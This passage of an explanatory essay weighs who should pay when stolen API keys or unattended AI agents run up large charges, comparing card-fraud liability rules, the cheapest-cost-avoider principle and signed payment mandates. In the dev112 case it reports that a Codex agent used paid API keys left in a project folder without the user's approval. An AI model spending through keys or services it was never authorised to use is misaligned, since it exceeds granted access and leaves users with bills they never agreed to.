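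Providers could also refuse to start an unattended agent until the user has entered a spending limit. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex's goal mode can already stop at a token budget. Goal mode would be a natural place to ask for a spending limit, because the user is already describing the task and expects to leave the agent alone.

### Who should bear the loss

Providers generally hold customers responsible for charges made with their keys and decide case by case whether to make an exception, so the results are hard to predict. The DN42 operator, whose agent had full access, reported a 71% reduction in charges, while dev112, who had never agreed to the spending, was at first given no reduction.

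Someone whose payment card is stolen has much stronger protection. In the United States, federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it and usually $500 after that, although customers who ignore their statements can lose more. European Union rules generally set the limit at €50, but remove it if the customer was grossly negligent.

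Under the American credit card rule, a customer would owe at most $50 even if a thief charged $82,314 to a stolen card, the same amount as the charges on the Mexican firm's key. But the rule probably doesn't cover a stolen API key, even if the provider bills a credit card, because the thief uses the key rather than the card, and the customer has already agreed to let the provider charge the card for use of the account.

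Extending the card rule to API keys would also do little for owners of agents that overspend, though it would help victims of theft much more. The rule treats a charge as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The DN42 operator had given the agent full access. dev112 had not agreed to the API charges, but had started the agent and may have received useful image analysis from it.

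Another approach is to assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, a party legal scholars call the cheapest cost avoider. The argument is that people take more care when they will have to pay, so the law should place the cost on those whose care would do the most good.

Google was best placed to prevent the losses from the Maps keys, since it could have done so by changing one default. In the DN42 case, the operator was better placed than AWS, which could not have known that the job needed only a $5 server.

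The Mexican firm's case is harder because the firm may have exposed its own key. Even so, Google was better able to stop the loss from growing. It could see use rise to hundreds of times the normal level, and the firm could not yet set a monthly cap on its Gemini spending.

dev112's case gives a different answer for each provider. OpenAI made the agent, ran the API and received the payment, so it could have designed Codex to ask before using a paid key. Google only received requests with a valid key, and had little reason to suspect that dev112 hadn't approved them. dev112 could have prevented both sets of charges by keeping the keys out of the project folder.

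These cases suggest that the customer should pay for unauthorised use up to the spending cap, and the provider should pay for anything above it. In the earlier example of a $500 cap with a ten-minute delay, the Mexican firm would have paid $500 and Google would have paid the remaining $286. At present the customer pays for use during the delay, although only Google can shorten it. Under the proposed rule, Google would save money by stopping use sooner, and customers would have a reason to choose a sensible cap.

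The provider may also lose less than the amount it billed. When Google waives a charge, it loses only what it spent running the model, unless it could have sold the stolen capacity to someone else. AWS may lose more when a thief uses Claude, because it may owe Anthropic part of the charge.

This kind of protection would attract fraud. A customer could sell a key to a reseller, let buyers use it and then report it stolen. Providers would probably respond with more identity checks, lower limits for new customers or higher prices. Making customers pay up to their cap would discourage some of this fraud, and the law could also require customers to revoke the key promptly.

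Signed mandates would give both sides better evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that banks and regulators need to know what a user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it. Mastercard has contributed a system called Verifiable Intent, which lets banks and merchants check this for themselves. But the FIDO Alliance sets technical standards, not liability rules, and AP2's specification leaves others to handle disputes. If a misleading product description led an agent to buy the wrong trainers for $199 under a $200 mandate, the evidence could even count against the user, because it would show a purchase within the limits they had signed.
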